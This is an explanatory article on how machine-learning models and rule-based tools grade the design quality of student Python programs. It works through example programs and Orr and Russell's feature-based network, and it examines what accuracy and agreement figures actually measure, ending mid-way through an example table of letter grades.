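# Grading Program Design by Machine: How Well Models Reproduce Instructor Grades, and What the Agreement Justifies

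## Program design and how instructors grade it

Program design is how a student has organised and written the code, as distinct from whether the program works. It includes how the code is divided into functions, how simple its logic is, how informative its names are, and whether it repeats the same lines. Instructors and teaching assistants usually grade design by reading the code. Automated grading instead uses a model trained on programs that instructors have already graded. The model's developers then have it grade new programs, and they usually report how closely its grades match the instructors'.

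Two short programs in Python, a common language for first programming courses, show what there is to grade. Both take the quiz marks of two students and print each student's average with a pass or a fail. Here is a poorly designed version, built around a function (a named block of code) called `calc`:

```python
x = [62, 71, 58]
y = [45, 39, 51]
t = 0

def calc():
    global t
    t = 0
    for i in x:
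        t = t + i
    t = t / 3
    if (t >= 50) == True:
        print("Ana", round(t, 1), "pass")
    else:
        print("Ana", round(t, 1), "fail")
    t = 0
    for i in y:
        t = t + i
    t = t / 3
    if (t >= 50) == True:
        print("Ben", round(t, 1), "pass")
    else:
        print("Ben", round(t, 1), "fail")

calc()
```

A better version does the same work with two small functions, `average` and `report`:

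```python
PASS_MARK = 50

def average(marks):
    """Return the mean of a list of marks."""
    return sum(marks) / len(marks)

def report(name, marks):
    """Print a student's average and whether it is a pass."""
    mean = average(marks)
    if mean >= PASS_MARK:
        result = "pass"
    else:
        result = "fail"
    print(name, round(mean, 1), result)

report("Ana", [62, 71, 58])
report("Ben", [45, 39, 51])
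```

Each prints `Ana 63.7 pass` and then `Ben 45.0 fail`. An instructor reading the `calc` program would probably start with the names, since `x`, `t` and `calc` don't suggest marks or averages. `t` is also a global variable, which any part of the program can change, so in a longer file a reader would have to search everywhere to know its value. The same eight lines appear twice. The test `(t >= 50) == True` is clumsy, because `t >= 50` is already either true or false. The numbers 3 and 50 are unexplained, which programmers call "magic numbers". *Introducing Code Quality at CS1 Level* (Izu, Mirolo and colleagues, 2024) includes all of these faults in its catalogue of 63 kinds of defect for first university programming courses.

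None of this affects today's output, but it matters when somebody has to change the program. Adding a third student takes one more line in the `report` program, and another list plus eight copied lines in the `calc` program. If the class takes a fourth quiz, the `calc` program keeps dividing by 3 and prints wrong averages with no error message until someone finds and corrects both places. Kirk, Luxton-Reilly and Tempero (2020), in *Supporting teachers and learners of programming by understanding feedback*, say the reason for teaching structure is that a software organisation's biggest costs come after it first delivers a program, when people extend it, move it to other systems and repair it.

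### Why output tests are not enough

Courses often check student programs with unit tests, which run a piece of code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Both programs above pass a test of their printed lines. Orr and Russell (2021) observe in *Automatic Assessment of the Design Quality of Python Programs with Personalized Feedback* that unit tests are generally sufficient for checking whether a program works. However, a test only covers the inputs its author thought of.

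Tests that check a program's output can't assess its design, because design doesn't affect the output. Python computes the same number whether the variable is called `t` or `mean`. In *A Systematic Mapping Study of Code Quality in Education*, Keuning and colleagues (2023) study static properties, which a reader can observe directly in the source code, and exclude dynamic ones such as correctness and speed, which concern the running program. They also warn that "code quality", the usual term in the research literature, has no single clear meaning. Other researchers use "code style" or "design quality" to mean much the same thing.

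### What a rubric covers

Courses normally give graders a rubric for grading design. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025) list a rubric's parts as the criteria, the definitions of quality and a strategy for turning judgements into scores. Most course rubrics give correctness its own column. Harvey Mudd College's *Grading Rubric* has separate columns for clarity, elegance and style, and the University of Washington's *Programming Assignment Rubric* separates a program's behaviour from its "concepts" and "quality".

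Stegeman and colleagues developed a widely cited rubric for introductory courses, drawing its criteria from interviews with teachers. As Izu and colleagues summarise it, the rubric has four main headings: documentation (names and comments), presentation (layout and formatting), algorithms (the flow of the program and its expressions) and structure (how the student has split the program into parts). Kirk and colleagues later built on it with eight principles that are more abstract. Izu and colleagues chose these principles as their general framework for code quality, because other lists covered only what a tool could detect or were aimed at large professional systems, and used them to label teaching activities. The `calc` program breaks seven of the eight principles.

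| Principle | Meaning | Fault in the `calc` program |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory language | The code makes its purpose plain | Names such as `x` and `t`; unexplained 3 and 50 |
| Clear layout | A reader can tell the parts apart | None worth a deduction |
| Simple constructs | No more complexity than the reader needs | `(t >= 50) == True` |
| Consistent design | Similar things look and behave alike | `t` is first a total, then an average |
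| Non-redundant content | Everything in the code has a use | The opening `t = 0`, which `calc` at once repeats |
| Appropriate implementation | The chosen means suit the problem | A hand-written loop where `sum` would do |
| Avoid duplication | No repeated code | The same eight lines for each student |
| Modular structure | Related code sits together, with few dependencies between groups | One function does everything, through a global variable |

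Besides a list of criteria, a rubric needs levels that define how far a fault lowers the grade, and the wording of these levels is less precise. In the King's College London rubric that Messer and colleagues reprint, from a first-year Java programming course, a program earns a B for "code elegance" if the student could have rewritten "only a few" segments to make them easier to reuse, and a C if "many". The rubric doesn't define the boundary between the two. An F describes a program with all its code in a single class or function, which two graders could more easily agree on.

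### Rules and judgements

Some criteria can be checked almost mechanically. Orr and Russell give the example of global variables, which programmers widely regard as poor design and which are easy to find. Programs called linters search source code for such faults. Pylint, a linter for Python, reports global variables, overlong functions and functions that take too many arguments. Alongside its graded levels, Harvey Mudd College sets fixed rules, including no top-level variables and no unnamed constants other than 0 and 1.

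Even these rules need some interpretation. `PASS_MARK` in the better program is defined at the top level, outside any function. Harvey Mudd's course uses C++, where a programmer can declare a constant that the rest of the program cannot change. Python has no equivalent for an ordinary number, and the capital letters are the only sign that the value should stay fixed. A crude count of top-level names would therefore penalize the `report` program for the line that removed its magic number.

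Other criteria always depend on the task. Orr and Russell write that what counts as too many functions, or as simple logic, depends on the problem the program is meant to solve. The lowest level for elegance at Harvey Mudd College covers both programs written as one undivided block and programs with too many helper functions, but gives no number for either. Sources that do give numbers differ. Colgate University's *Criteria for high quality code* suggest that a method (a function belonging to a class) of more than 15 lines may offer a chance to split it up. The catalogue by Izu and colleagues lists functions of more than 20 statements, but as one of the few defects that may not need fixing. Izu and colleagues also quote the software writers Fowler and Beck, who become suspicious at a dozen lines of Java but add that some long methods "are just fine".

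Naming is no simpler to grade. Grinnell College's *General Programming Rubric* notes that conventional uses often benefit from short names, such as `r` and `c` for the rows and columns of a grid. A minimum length for names would catch `t` in the `calc` program but would also penalise good code elsewhere.

*Beyond Functionality* (Oliveira, Silva and Brunet, 2025) describes the clearest case of dependence on the task, an exercise from the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil on finding the smallest element of a list. Instructors wanted students to go through the list once, remembering the smallest value so far. Some students instead sorted the whole list and took the first item, a few of them with Python's built-in `sort()`. Their programs passed the output tests, but the students had skipped the intended practice, used a slower method and, with `sort()`, rearranged the original list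 as a side effect. A built-in function that improves the quiz program is therefore a fault in this one, and it might be a fault in the quiz program too if the week's lesson were about loops.

Oliveira and colleagues tried to turn their instructors' expectation into a rule. Their "design test" searches the source code for calls to `sort()` and for nested loops, a common sign of a hand-written sort. They knew it would make errors in both directions, since some sorting methods need no nested loops and some nested loops sort nothing. The test classified 98.6 per cent of 1,714 student programs correctly. However, the other figures they report imply that only some 3 or 4 per cent of the programs sorted anything, so a test that flagged nothing would have scored about 96 per cent. Of the programs the test flagged, 23 per cent did not sort anything, and it missed 16 per cent of those that did. The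 test covered one narrow, fairly concrete expectation in one course.

Educators largely agree on general principles. For *CSM* (2025), Kirk, Luxton-Reilly and Tempero surveyed educators internationally about a model of eight principles, and 52 contributed to its evaluation and refinement. Five of the principles won at least 84 per cent agreement, and the other three at least 66 per cent. But agreeing that a program should avoid duplication is easier than agreeing whether two similar blocks count as duplicates, and the same researchers found much inconsistent low-level advice in existing style guides. Izu and colleagues, the working group behind the defect catalogue, dropped 35 of the 282 examples they had assembled because the supposed defect seemed marginal or arguably not a defect.

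### Why courses want to automate the work

According to Oliveira and colleagues, a typical introductory class at Campina Grande has 90 students and produces around 270 submissions. At ten minutes each, grading them would take 45 hours. Orr and Russell say that the labour of grading limits personalised feedback on design to small classes.

Large courses usually respond by hiring more graders, typically teaching assistants, and Messer and colleagues note that this raises the risk of different people applying the same rubric differently. Delay is also a problem. *Teaching and Assessing at scale*, a case study of programming coursework, describes a course that gave students detailed comments on a draft so they could improve it before the final deadline. This put heavy pressure on markers, because comments that arrived too late would be useless. The University of Auckland's *Automated Code Style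 Feedback* project, which plans to check style automatically in more than 25 courses, aims to make feedback instant, consistent, fair and efficient, though a tool can also apply a bad rule consistently.

In many courses nobody grades design, so the alternative to a machine's grade may well be no grade at all. Izu and colleagues attribute the lack of design grading partly to large classes and automatic graders that reward correct output, and they cite an analysis in which only 41 of 141 introductory course syllabuses mentioned code quality. Of the 28 teaching activities on code quality they collected, five carried a grade for it. They also report a study by De Ruvo and colleagues in which half the students in a first course submitted code with style problems, many of which still appeared in fourth-year work.

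Linters can grade the aspects of program design that reduce to rules. A model trained on past instructor grades, such as the one Orr and Russell built in 2021, is meant to grade the rest. Nobody has to specify how many functions are too many for a given assignment, because the model can learn a workable range from programs that instructors graded highly, but it will also learn anything else that influenced those grades.

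### Three questions about a matching grade

Suppose a grading model gives the `calc` program 55 out of 100, and the instructor who graded it last year also gave it 55. That is evidence about whether the model matches past grades. The model's makers can test this fairly directly if they set aside a few hundred graded programs.

Those past grades may not have been consistent. A colleague might have given the same program 70, because they care less about global variables or were in a better mood. The model's 55 would then reproduce one instructor's judgment on a particular day. Messer and colleagues found that even graders who shared a rubric agreed very little.

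Even if every instructor in the department would have given 55, the grades might not measure design, because graders can agree with one another about the wrong thing. If a course's assistants all rewarded plentiful comments and hardly looked at the rest of each program, their grades would be highly consistent, and a model could match them closely by counting comments. A badly organised program with a comment on every line would still get a good grade. Real cases are probably less clear-cut, partly because people differ about what good design is. Izu and colleagues describe an earlier set of 34 interviews in which students and professional developers mentioned readability most often as a mark of quality, whereas educators put structure first. After interviewing developers, Börstler (2023) concluded that some of the properties they consider most important lack clear definitions and are difficult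 to capture.

The three questions also require different evidence. Old grades are enough to test whether a model matches them. To test whether the grades were consistent, a course needs at least two independent grades for the same program, which it does not have if each program went to a single grader. Grades alone cannot show whether they measure design. Somebody also has to look at the programs, for instance by rewriting `calc` as `average` and `report` and seeing whether the grade goes up.

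## Building a grading model from past instructor grades

Orr and Russell describe their 2021 model as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to explicitly predict the design quality of programs in education. Singh, Srikant and Aggarwal (2016), in *Question Independent Grading using Machine Learning*, had already trained models on experts' grades of code, but those experts were grading how well a program solved its problem. Orr and Russell's model is small enough to follow from a student's file to a grade.

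Orr and Russell collected 517 programs over three years from an introductory Python course. The programs came from four assignments: Travel, which calculates the distance a vehicle covers at constant speed (118 programs); Budget, which compares spending with a limit (168); Rock-Paper-Scissors (111); and the dice game Craps (120). The Craps programs also had to handle errors and save the player's winnings to a file. Each program had an instructor's design grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 55 out of 100 became 0.55.

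Assembling such a collection can be laborious. Rainey and Roberts (2026), in *Leveraging BART to Assess CS1 C++ Programming Assignments using Rubric-based Criteria*, had to match grade spreadsheets, rubric files and archived code that their course had stored separately and inconsistently. They could not use semesters missing any of the three. Most of the 2,404 submissions they ended up with had received an A, so the model had few examples of weak work to learn from.

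### From a program to 33 numbers

A neural network works on numbers, so the builder has to turn each program into a list of them. Orr and Russell start from the program's syntax tree, which Python's own standard library can produce. The parser splits the text into tokens (names, numbers, symbols) and arranges them by grammatical role. For the line `mean = average(marks)` in the `report` program, the tree looks like this, slightly simplified:

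```
Assign
├── Name: mean
└── Call
    ├── Name: average
    └── Name: marks
```

Counting the `Assign` nodes in the whole tree gives the number of assignments, and counting the `Call` nodes gives the number of function calls. Orr and Russell use 33 features of this sort. Some are plain counts, others are averages or ratios, such as the number of tree nodes per function. Here are ten of them for the two quiz programs:

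| Feature | `calc` program | `report` program |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 2 |
| Total lines, including blank ones | 24 | 17 |
| Average lines per function | 18 | 5.5 |
| Assignments | 9 | 4 |
| "If" statements | 2 | 1 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 1 |
| Numbers written in the code | 17 | 8 |
| Global variables | 1 | 0 |
| "Return" statements | 0 | 1 |
| Comments | 0 | 0 |

Even counting requires decisions. The table counts a global variable only if a function declares it with the keyword `global`. If every variable defined at the top level counted, the figures would be 3 and 1. The zero for comments in the `report` program is also debatable, because the program has two explanatory strings under its function headings. Python's parser treats those as strings and discards ordinary comments, which begin with `#`, so whoever builds the model has to count comments from the source text and decide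 whether to include the strings.

Most of these numbers differ between the two programs, but the list has large gaps. Renaming `t` to `total` throughout the `calc` program would change only one of the 33 features, the share of white space in the file, because the new name has more letters. No feature counts loops or detects repeated lines, although copying eight lines does raise several totals. Some features, such as the average line number at which "if" statements appear, are only loosely connected with design.

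### From 33 numbers to a grade

The network has one hidden layer, a row of 32 units between the features and the grade. Each unit multiplies every feature by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. This last step is called ReLU. A final unit takes a weighted sum of the 32 results and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, written σ:

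```
h_j = ReLU(w_1j·x_1 + w_2j·x_2 + ... + w_33j·x_33)    for j = 1 to 32
y   = σ(v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + ... + v_32·h_32)

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

Here `x_1` to `x_33` are the features, `w` and `v` are the weights, and `y` is the predicted grade. A final sum of 0.2 gives a grade of 0.55, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. With the hidden layer, extra functions can raise the predicted grade up to a point and lower it beyond that, which is impossible with a single weighted sum of the features.

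Training means finding weights whose predictions come close to the instructors' grades. The quantity to minimise is the mean squared error:

```
MSE = (1/n) · [(g_1 - y_1)² + (g_2 - y_2)² + ... + (g_n - y_n)²]
```

where `g_k` is the instructor's grade for program k and `n` is the number of programs. Squaring makes large misses expensive: a gap of 0.2 costs four times as much as a gap of 0.1. The training procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, and Orr and Russell ran it through the training programs 250 times.

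The formulas contain 1,088 weights (33 × 32, plus 32), while Travel has 118 programs. A network with that many weights can fit its training grades by memorising quirks of individual programs. Orr and Russell therefore added a penalty for large weights. They also used a development set of graded programs to compare the versions of the network from the 250 training rounds, and chose the one that did best.

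With so little data, the random starting weights affect the grades, so two training runs can grade the same program differently. Orr and Russell trained ten networks from different starting points and averaged their predictions. The average beat a single network on all four assignments. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same file always gets the same grade.

### Hand-made features or a language model

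Orr and Russell avoided deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns its own features from the raw program. They had too few graded programs for it, and a person could not have interpreted the resulting features. The shortage of data is now less of an obstacle, because a builder can start from a model already trained on large amounts of ungraded code. Wu, Goodman and colleagues (2021) did this with *ProtoTransformer*, a system for labelling mistakes in exam programs, and improved their results by up to 30 points.

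One option is to train a language model further on graded work. Rainey and Roberts did this with BART, a fairly small language model, giving it both the rubric and the student's code. In one version, including the rubric reduced the average error from 13.2 points out of 100 to 12.0. These were grades for whole assignments, not for design alone. Another option is to give a general language model the rubric and ask for a grade, without training it on past grades. *Mark My Works*, a system from UNSW Canberra in Australia, combines unit tests with prompts that assign the model a role. In *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026) found no linear correlation between the system's scores and human scores on 79 submissions.

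Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper for Ofqual, the regulator of school qualifications in England, compares these approaches. Williamson is concerned with written exam answers, but the properties apply equally to programs:

| Property | Hand-made features | Deep network trained on graded work | Language model trained further on graded work | General language model with a rubric |
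|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully interpret how it produces a grade | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same work always gets the same grade | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| The builder controls the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the graded work | No |
| It may inherit bias from human graders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may inherit bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

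The 2021 model is only partly interpretable, despite the "yes" for interpretability. A reader can understand each of its inputs, but the grade comes from ten networks with 320 hidden units in total. Williamson describes a similar hybrid, in which known features feed a deep network, and says that finding out which features influence the mark takes further work. A linear regression on the same 33 features would be fully interpretable because it would have one weight for each feature.

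A model trained on past grades can reproduce the graders' biases. The number of empty lines is one of Orr and Russell's features, so if an assistant took marks off for blank lines, the model could do the same. A general language model hasn't been trained on the course's grades, but it has biases from other sources. Rainey and Roberts cite `using namespace std`, a line that introductory C++ courses often require and professional programmers discourage. A general model might penalise students for doing as their instructor asked. The "no" in the last column assumes a prompt without graded examples, since a few past grades in the prompt could pass on some of the graders' habits.

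Williamson points out that the builder of a feature-based model must also choose whether to include features such as length, which may bring the model's marks closer to human marks without being part of what the marks should measure. For program design, it is hard to decide whether length belongs in the model. Needless length is a fault, but total lines have little to do with design to the extent that they reflect how much a student attempted.

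Williamson cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which models trained for one essay question still tended to be more accurate than general ones. That research covers essays, and it used older language models than a course could use today. Language models are attractive for grading design in particular because they process names and comments directly, which the 33 features almost entirely leave out.

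### Written rules as the alternative

A course can also skip past grades altogether and write down what it wants. Orr (2022), in *Automatic Assessment of the Design Quality of Student Python and Java Programs*, did this a year after the neural network, arguing that students need comments on specific lines and that the network could only comment on a whole program. The new system consists of logical rules about the syntax tree. The one for global variables is:

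```
Fun(f) ∧ Desc(f, s) ∧ Global(s)  ⟹  M(f, s)
```

The first rule reports a mistake at `s` in `f` if `f` is a function and `s` is a `global` statement somewhere below `f` in the tree. A second rule reports any `return` that is below a function but not directly under it, such as one inside a loop. Orr's example is a function that searches a list and returns a value's position as soon as it finds the value. If the value is missing, the function silently returns `None`, and code that expects a number may crash.

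The same rule also flags harmless code. It reports both return lines in a function that returns "pass" in one branch of an `if` statement and "fail" in the other, even though that function always returns something sensible. Another rule requires every program to have a function called `main`, so the `report` program from the quiz example would fail it. These are one department's policies, and many good programmers would disagree with some of them, but students can at least read them and know in advance what will count against them.

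Orr put the system online, where students could check their work as often as they liked before submitting it. Compared with earlier years, the number of flaws per program fell by 32.31 per cent for Rock-Paper-Scissors and 41.23 per cent for Craps, both Python assignments, and by 79.70 and 38.11 per cent for two Java assignments, an average of 47.84 per cent. But flaws in the Python programs were already falling before the system was introduced. Rock-Paper-Scissors programs averaged 4.57 flaws in 2018, 3.85 in 2019, 3.30 in 2020 and 2.64 in 2021, the first year with the system. Compared with 2020 alone, flaws per program fell by about 20 per cent for Rock-Paper-Scissors and about 33 per cent for Craps.

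The system that gave students the feedback also counted the flaws, and students knew that instructors would use its output as a guide when grading. The result therefore shows that students will remove faults that a tool points out to them, but it can't show whether the rest of their design improved. Orr says that the rules miss bad variable names, large blocks of repeated code and uninformative comments, and suggests that these may need machine learning. The 2021 network would not have filled that gap, since its features barely capture names or repetition and count comments regardless of their content.

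Rules also make mistakes of their own. The design test for needless sorting, which Oliveira and colleagues built with a tool called PyDesignWizard, is an example. Its counts explain how it could have an accuracy of 98.6 per cent when nearly a quarter of its flags were wrong:

| | Test flagged it | Test did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Program sorts | 49 | 9 |
| Program does not sort | 15 | 1,641 |

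Accuracy is (49 + 1,641) / 1,714, so it mostly reflects the 1,641 easy cases, the programs correctly left unflagged. Precision, the share of flagged programs that did sort a list, excludes those cases and is 49 / (49 + 15), or 77 per cent. Eight of the nine misses came from list operations such as `insert` and `pop`, which the test did not check for. An instructor could add these operations to the test, at the risk of flagging more students who use them for something else.

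### Holding back programs for the test

Oliveira and colleagues could check their test by reading the programs, because whether a program sorts a list has a definite answer, but a design grade doesn't have one. Builders of grading models usually hold back some graded programs during training, then compare the model's grades for those programs with the instructors' grades. The result depends heavily on which programs they hold back.

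| Held back for the test | What a good result would show |
|---|---|
| Programs chosen at random | The model can grade more programs like the ones it trained on |
| All programs by certain students | It can grade students whose other work it has not trained on |
| All programs from the latest year | It still matches when the students, and perhaps the graders, have changed |
| All programs for one assignment | It can grade a task for which it has no past grades |

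Random selection is the easiest of these tests to pass. It can put a student's Travel and Budget programs in the training set and the same student's Craps program in the test set. The model may then do well partly because that student always writes long functions and always gets a C. Splitting by student prevents this if the records identify students properly. Rainey and Roberts added a suffix to the identifiers of students who appeared in more than one semester. This is sensible for record-keeping, but splitting the data by these identifiers would treat a student repeating the course as two people, and could put two attempts at the same assignment on opposite sides of the split.

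The split by year comes closest to the real situation of a course that plans to use the model next year. From one year to the next, teaching assistants leave, the instructor changes an example in a lecture, and students pass around different advice. A random split hides these changes because it mixes the years.

A careful builder also keeps the development set separate from the final test set. Choosing the best of 250 rounds on one set of programs favours a version that happens to suit those programs, so its score on them will tend to be too high. Small test sets add noise. A fifth of the Travel programs is about 24, so one grade that is wrong by 0.5 adds about 0.02 to the average error, or two points on a 100-point scale.

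Orr and Russell do not say how they split their data for the main results. They mention a development set, but not how many programs they tested on or whether they separated them by student or year. The closest detail they give is that the same ten networks, used in a later feedback experiment, had been trained on programs from earlier years. It is therefore hard to predict from their accuracy figures, 83.67 to 94.27 per cent for the averaged networks, how well the networks would grade a new class. The same is true of Rainey and Roberts's results. They report results on a validation set, chose which version of the model to report by its score on validation data, and do not mention a split by student, semester or assignment.

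### Moving to a new assignment

Orr and Russell also trained a model on all four assignments together, but they do not report training on three and testing on the fourth. They concluded that a separate model for each assignment seemed worthwhile because expectations rose as the course went on. The features are another reason to train separate models. Twelve assignment statements might be a lot for Travel and very few for Craps. And if hardly any training program contains a `try` statement, which Python uses for handling errors, the network has had little chance to learn how to grade an assignment that requires one. Orr and Russell suggested transfer learning, which uses what a model has learned on one task as a starting point for another, but left it to future work.

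Training a separate model for each assignment requires collecting grades for that assignment first. The systematic review *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023) lists the need for a large set of graded programs as a limitation of the 2021 approach, whereas Orr and Russell say it needs only small amounts of training data. Both descriptions are fair, because a hundred or so programs is a tiny training set for machine learning but still more than an instructor has for a new assignment.

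Singh and colleagues tested this case properly, training on part of the work for eight questions and testing on all the work for 11 others. For each new question, their method gathers programs that pass the output tests and measures how far a student's attempt falls short of the closest one, so nobody has to grade any work on that question first. On the unseen questions, its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' (1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step), compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for models trained separately for each question. The average error differed more, at 0.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the separate models. The model could still put programs in roughly the right order, but its grades were less accurate.

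That method would not transfer directly to grading design, because it relies on output tests to find good examples. The `calc` program passes its output test, so it would become one of the examples that everyone else's program is expected to match.

The ProtoTransformer system needs a few graded answers to each new question. Wu and colleagues measured it by average precision, which is high when a model ranks programs that have a certain mistake above those that don't. It reached 88 per cent on unseen exam questions, against 65 per cent for ordinary training and 82 per cent for teaching assistants. This task also differed from grading design, since the labels described misconceptions in a student's solution. Wu and colleagues removed all inline comments from the programs and, in one version, replaced variable and function names with arbitrary tokens. Those steps make sense for finding mistakes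 in logic, but they would remove much of the information a model needs to grade design.

There is decent evidence that models can grade logic on new tasks, though somewhat less accurately. To check whether a model can do the same for design, a course would have to run its own test on a whole assignment left out of the model's training data.

### Students who write code with AI

The programs students submit can change even when the assignment doesn't. Those in the 2021 study were written before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined 2,066 submissions for one task in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University, from autumn 2020 to spring 2025. The task stayed essentially the same throughout, and nearly everyone who attempted it got full marks in nine of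 the ten semesters. Yet the final programs became significantly longer after autumn 2022. Zhang and colleagues had no direct record of the cause but suspect that students were pasting in code from language models, which the course prohibited for this work.

Larger projects show a similar change. Shakil, Brabrand and Denny (2026), in *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era*, studied 260 team projects from a final-year course at the University of Auckland. The median project grew from about 3,400 lines of code in 2021–2023 to about 10,000 in 2024–2025. Functions also had more branches on average, while the proportion of comments showed no clear trend. Error-handling lines rose from 4.8 per thousand in 2023 to 13 in 2025, but had been 10 in 2021. Shakil and colleagues did not observe AI use either, and note that staff, assessment criteria and project types changed over the same years.

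Neither course resembles a first course in Python, so the size of these changes may not carry over. But the properties that changed are similar to ones the 2021 model counts, including total lines, "if" statements and error handling. Suppose a network trained on programs of about 100 lines receives one of 300. If the raw line count is an input, it contributes three times its usual amount to every sum in the hidden layer, and the program could get a grade close to 0 or 1 because of its length alone. Training would not have corrected this, because no program in the training data was that long.

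The relation between code and grades may also change. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) reports an experiment in which two groups of students learning C took turns having access to ChatGPT. Whichever group had access received higher rubric scores, including for readability. Tidy code used to be fairly good evidence of a careful student. Instructors who know that a tool may have tidied the code might start grading it more strictly, or give more weight to faults the tool leaves behind. A model trained on the old grades would keep applying the old standard.

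Instructors can check whether this has happened by grading a sample of the current year's programs without seeing the model's grades, then comparing the two sets of grades. If the difference is clearly larger than it was on older programs, the model needs recent grades to train on, and the course has to keep paying people to produce them.

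## What an agreement figure measures

Orr and Russell compared the instructors' grades with predictions from five kinds of model: linear regression, linear regression with a sigmoid, a decision tree, the single network, and the average of ten networks. The decision tree reaches a grade through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The table gives each model's "average accuracy", with its mean squared error in brackets.

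| Model | Travel | Budget | Rock-Paper-Scissors | Craps | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 93.09% (0.009) | 87.43% (0.032) | 83.2% (0.038) | 84.06% (0.043) | 87.03% (0.027) |
| Linear regression with sigmoid | 89.60% (0.022) | 85.13% (0.046) | 77.91% (0.086) | 81.43% (0.063) | 80.64% (0.070) |
| Decision tree | 90.10% (0.018) | 87.26% (0.031) | 77.33% (0.078) | 79.41% (0.072) | 81.42% (0.076) |
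| Single network | 93.48% (0.007) | 88.48% (0.024) | 83.9% (0.041) | 79.57% (0.080) | 85.61% (0.033) |
| Ten networks averaged | 94.27% (0.005) | 90.14% (0.022) | 87.66% (0.022) | 83.67% (0.053) | 86.99% (0.031) |

The averaged networks, the most complicated model, did best on three of the four assignments. Linear regression, the easiest model for a person to interpret, was slightly ahead on both measures for Craps, the hardest assignment, and for the combined data. Orr and Russell suspect that networks make overconfident predictions for unusual programs, and that a few of these predictions worsened the networks' result on Craps.

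The averaged networks did better with a separate model for each assignment, but linear regression did not. The networks' four separate results, weighted by the number of programs, average 89.05 per cent, about two points higher than when the same method was trained on all four assignments together. For linear regression, the weighted average is 87.03 per cent, the same as its combined result.

Orr and Russell suggest that these figures may be close to a realistic ceiling, which depends on how much instructors agree with one another. Before considering that ceiling, a reader needs to know what 94 per cent is a percentage of.

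### Accuracy as one minus the average error

It is not the percentage of programs that received the right grade. With `g` for the instructor's grade and `y` for the model's, as before, the formula is:

```
average accuracy = (1/n) · [(1 - |g_1 - y_1|) + ... + (1 - |g_n - y_n|)]
                 = 1 - mean absolute error
```

If the instructor gives the `calc` program 0.55 and the model gives it 0.70, the gap is 0.15 and the model's grade counts as 85 per cent accurate. A model that missed every Travel grade by 0.0573 would score 94.27 per cent without reproducing any of them. The reported accuracies look less impressive when expressed as errors on a 100-point scale. The averaged networks were off by an average of 5.7 points for Travel, 9.9 for Budget, 12.3 for Rock-Paper-Scissors and 16.3 for Craps.

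The grading scale inflates the percentage. A model would score 0 per cent only if the instructors gave every program either 0 or 1 and the model gave each one the opposite grade. If instructors never grade below 0.5, a rule that gives every program 0.75 scores at least 75 per cent.

Average accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model that grades everyone 0.1 too high gets 90 per cent, and so does one that grades half the class 0.1 too high and the rest 0.1 too low. An instructor could correct the first model's grades by subtracting 0.1 from each, but no single adjustment would correct the second model's grades.

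The average error also doesn't distinguish many small errors from a few large ones, but the squared error helps to do so. Budget and Rock-Paper-Scissors have the same squared error, 0.022, although Budget's average error is clearly smaller. Budget must therefore have had more very large misses.

### A rule that ignores the program

Suppose instructors gave 0.9 to 70 programs, 0.8 to 20 and 0.5 to the remaining 10. A constant predictor gives every program the same grade without anyone opening the file. Here is how it does if that grade is 0.9:

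```
mean absolute error = (70 × 0 + 20 × 0.1  + 10 × 0.4)  / 100 = 0.06
average accuracy    = 1 - 0.06                               = 94%
mean squared error  = (70 × 0 + 20 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.018
```

This is almost the accuracy that the averaged networks reached on Travel, so an average accuracy of 94 per cent isn't enough, on its own, to show that those networks learned anything. The example doesn't show that they learned nothing, however, because the rule's squared error is more than three times Travel's 0.005. The rule is wrong by 0.4 on all ten of the weakest programs.

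Different constants suit different measures. The median grade, 0.9 in this class, gives the highest average accuracy. The mean, 0.84, gives only 91.6 per cent but has the lowest squared error of any constant, 0.0144, which is by definition the variance of the grades. That makes the variance a natural yardstick for a model:

```
share of variance explained = 1 - (mean squared error / variance of the grades)
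```

A share of 0 means that the model did no better than giving everyone the class average, and a share of 1 means that it reproduced every grade. The share depends heavily on how spread out the grades were, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The averaged networks had a squared error of 0.022 on both Budget and Rock-Paper-Scissors. With that error, the model explains 2 per cent of the variance if the grades have a standard deviation of 0.15 and 65 per cent if it is 0.25.

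Orr and Russell don't report the spread of the grades, a constant predictor's result, or a correlation, so a reader can't tell which of these possibilities is nearer the truth. For the networks to have a smaller squared error than giving every student the class average, the grades would have to be spread widely enough. For Travel, their standard deviation would have to exceed about 0.07, which is what grades spread evenly over the top quarter of the scale would have. For Craps, it would have to exceed 0.23, about what grades spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 would have.

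Two details hint that the grades varied, though neither gives a standard deviation. Orr and Russell treated programs that scored above 0.75 as good examples for generating feedback, so presumably a fair number scored lower. In their later feedback study, the Rock-Paper-Scissors programs of 15 volunteers averaged 68.33 per cent before revision.

A model can easily do worse than a constant predictor, so the weaker models in the table can't stand in for one. Orr and Russell let the decision tree apply up to ten yes/no tests in a row, which allows up to 1,024 end points. With only about 100 programs per assignment, such a tree can put each training program at its own end point, and then give a new program the grade of the training program at the end point it reaches.

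### One table of letter grades, several measures

Many courses give letters, and for those the usual measures start from a table of counts. In this invented example, an instructor and a model have each graded the same 100 programs:

| | Model: A | Model: B | Model: C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor: A | 76 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Instructor: B | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Instructor: C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
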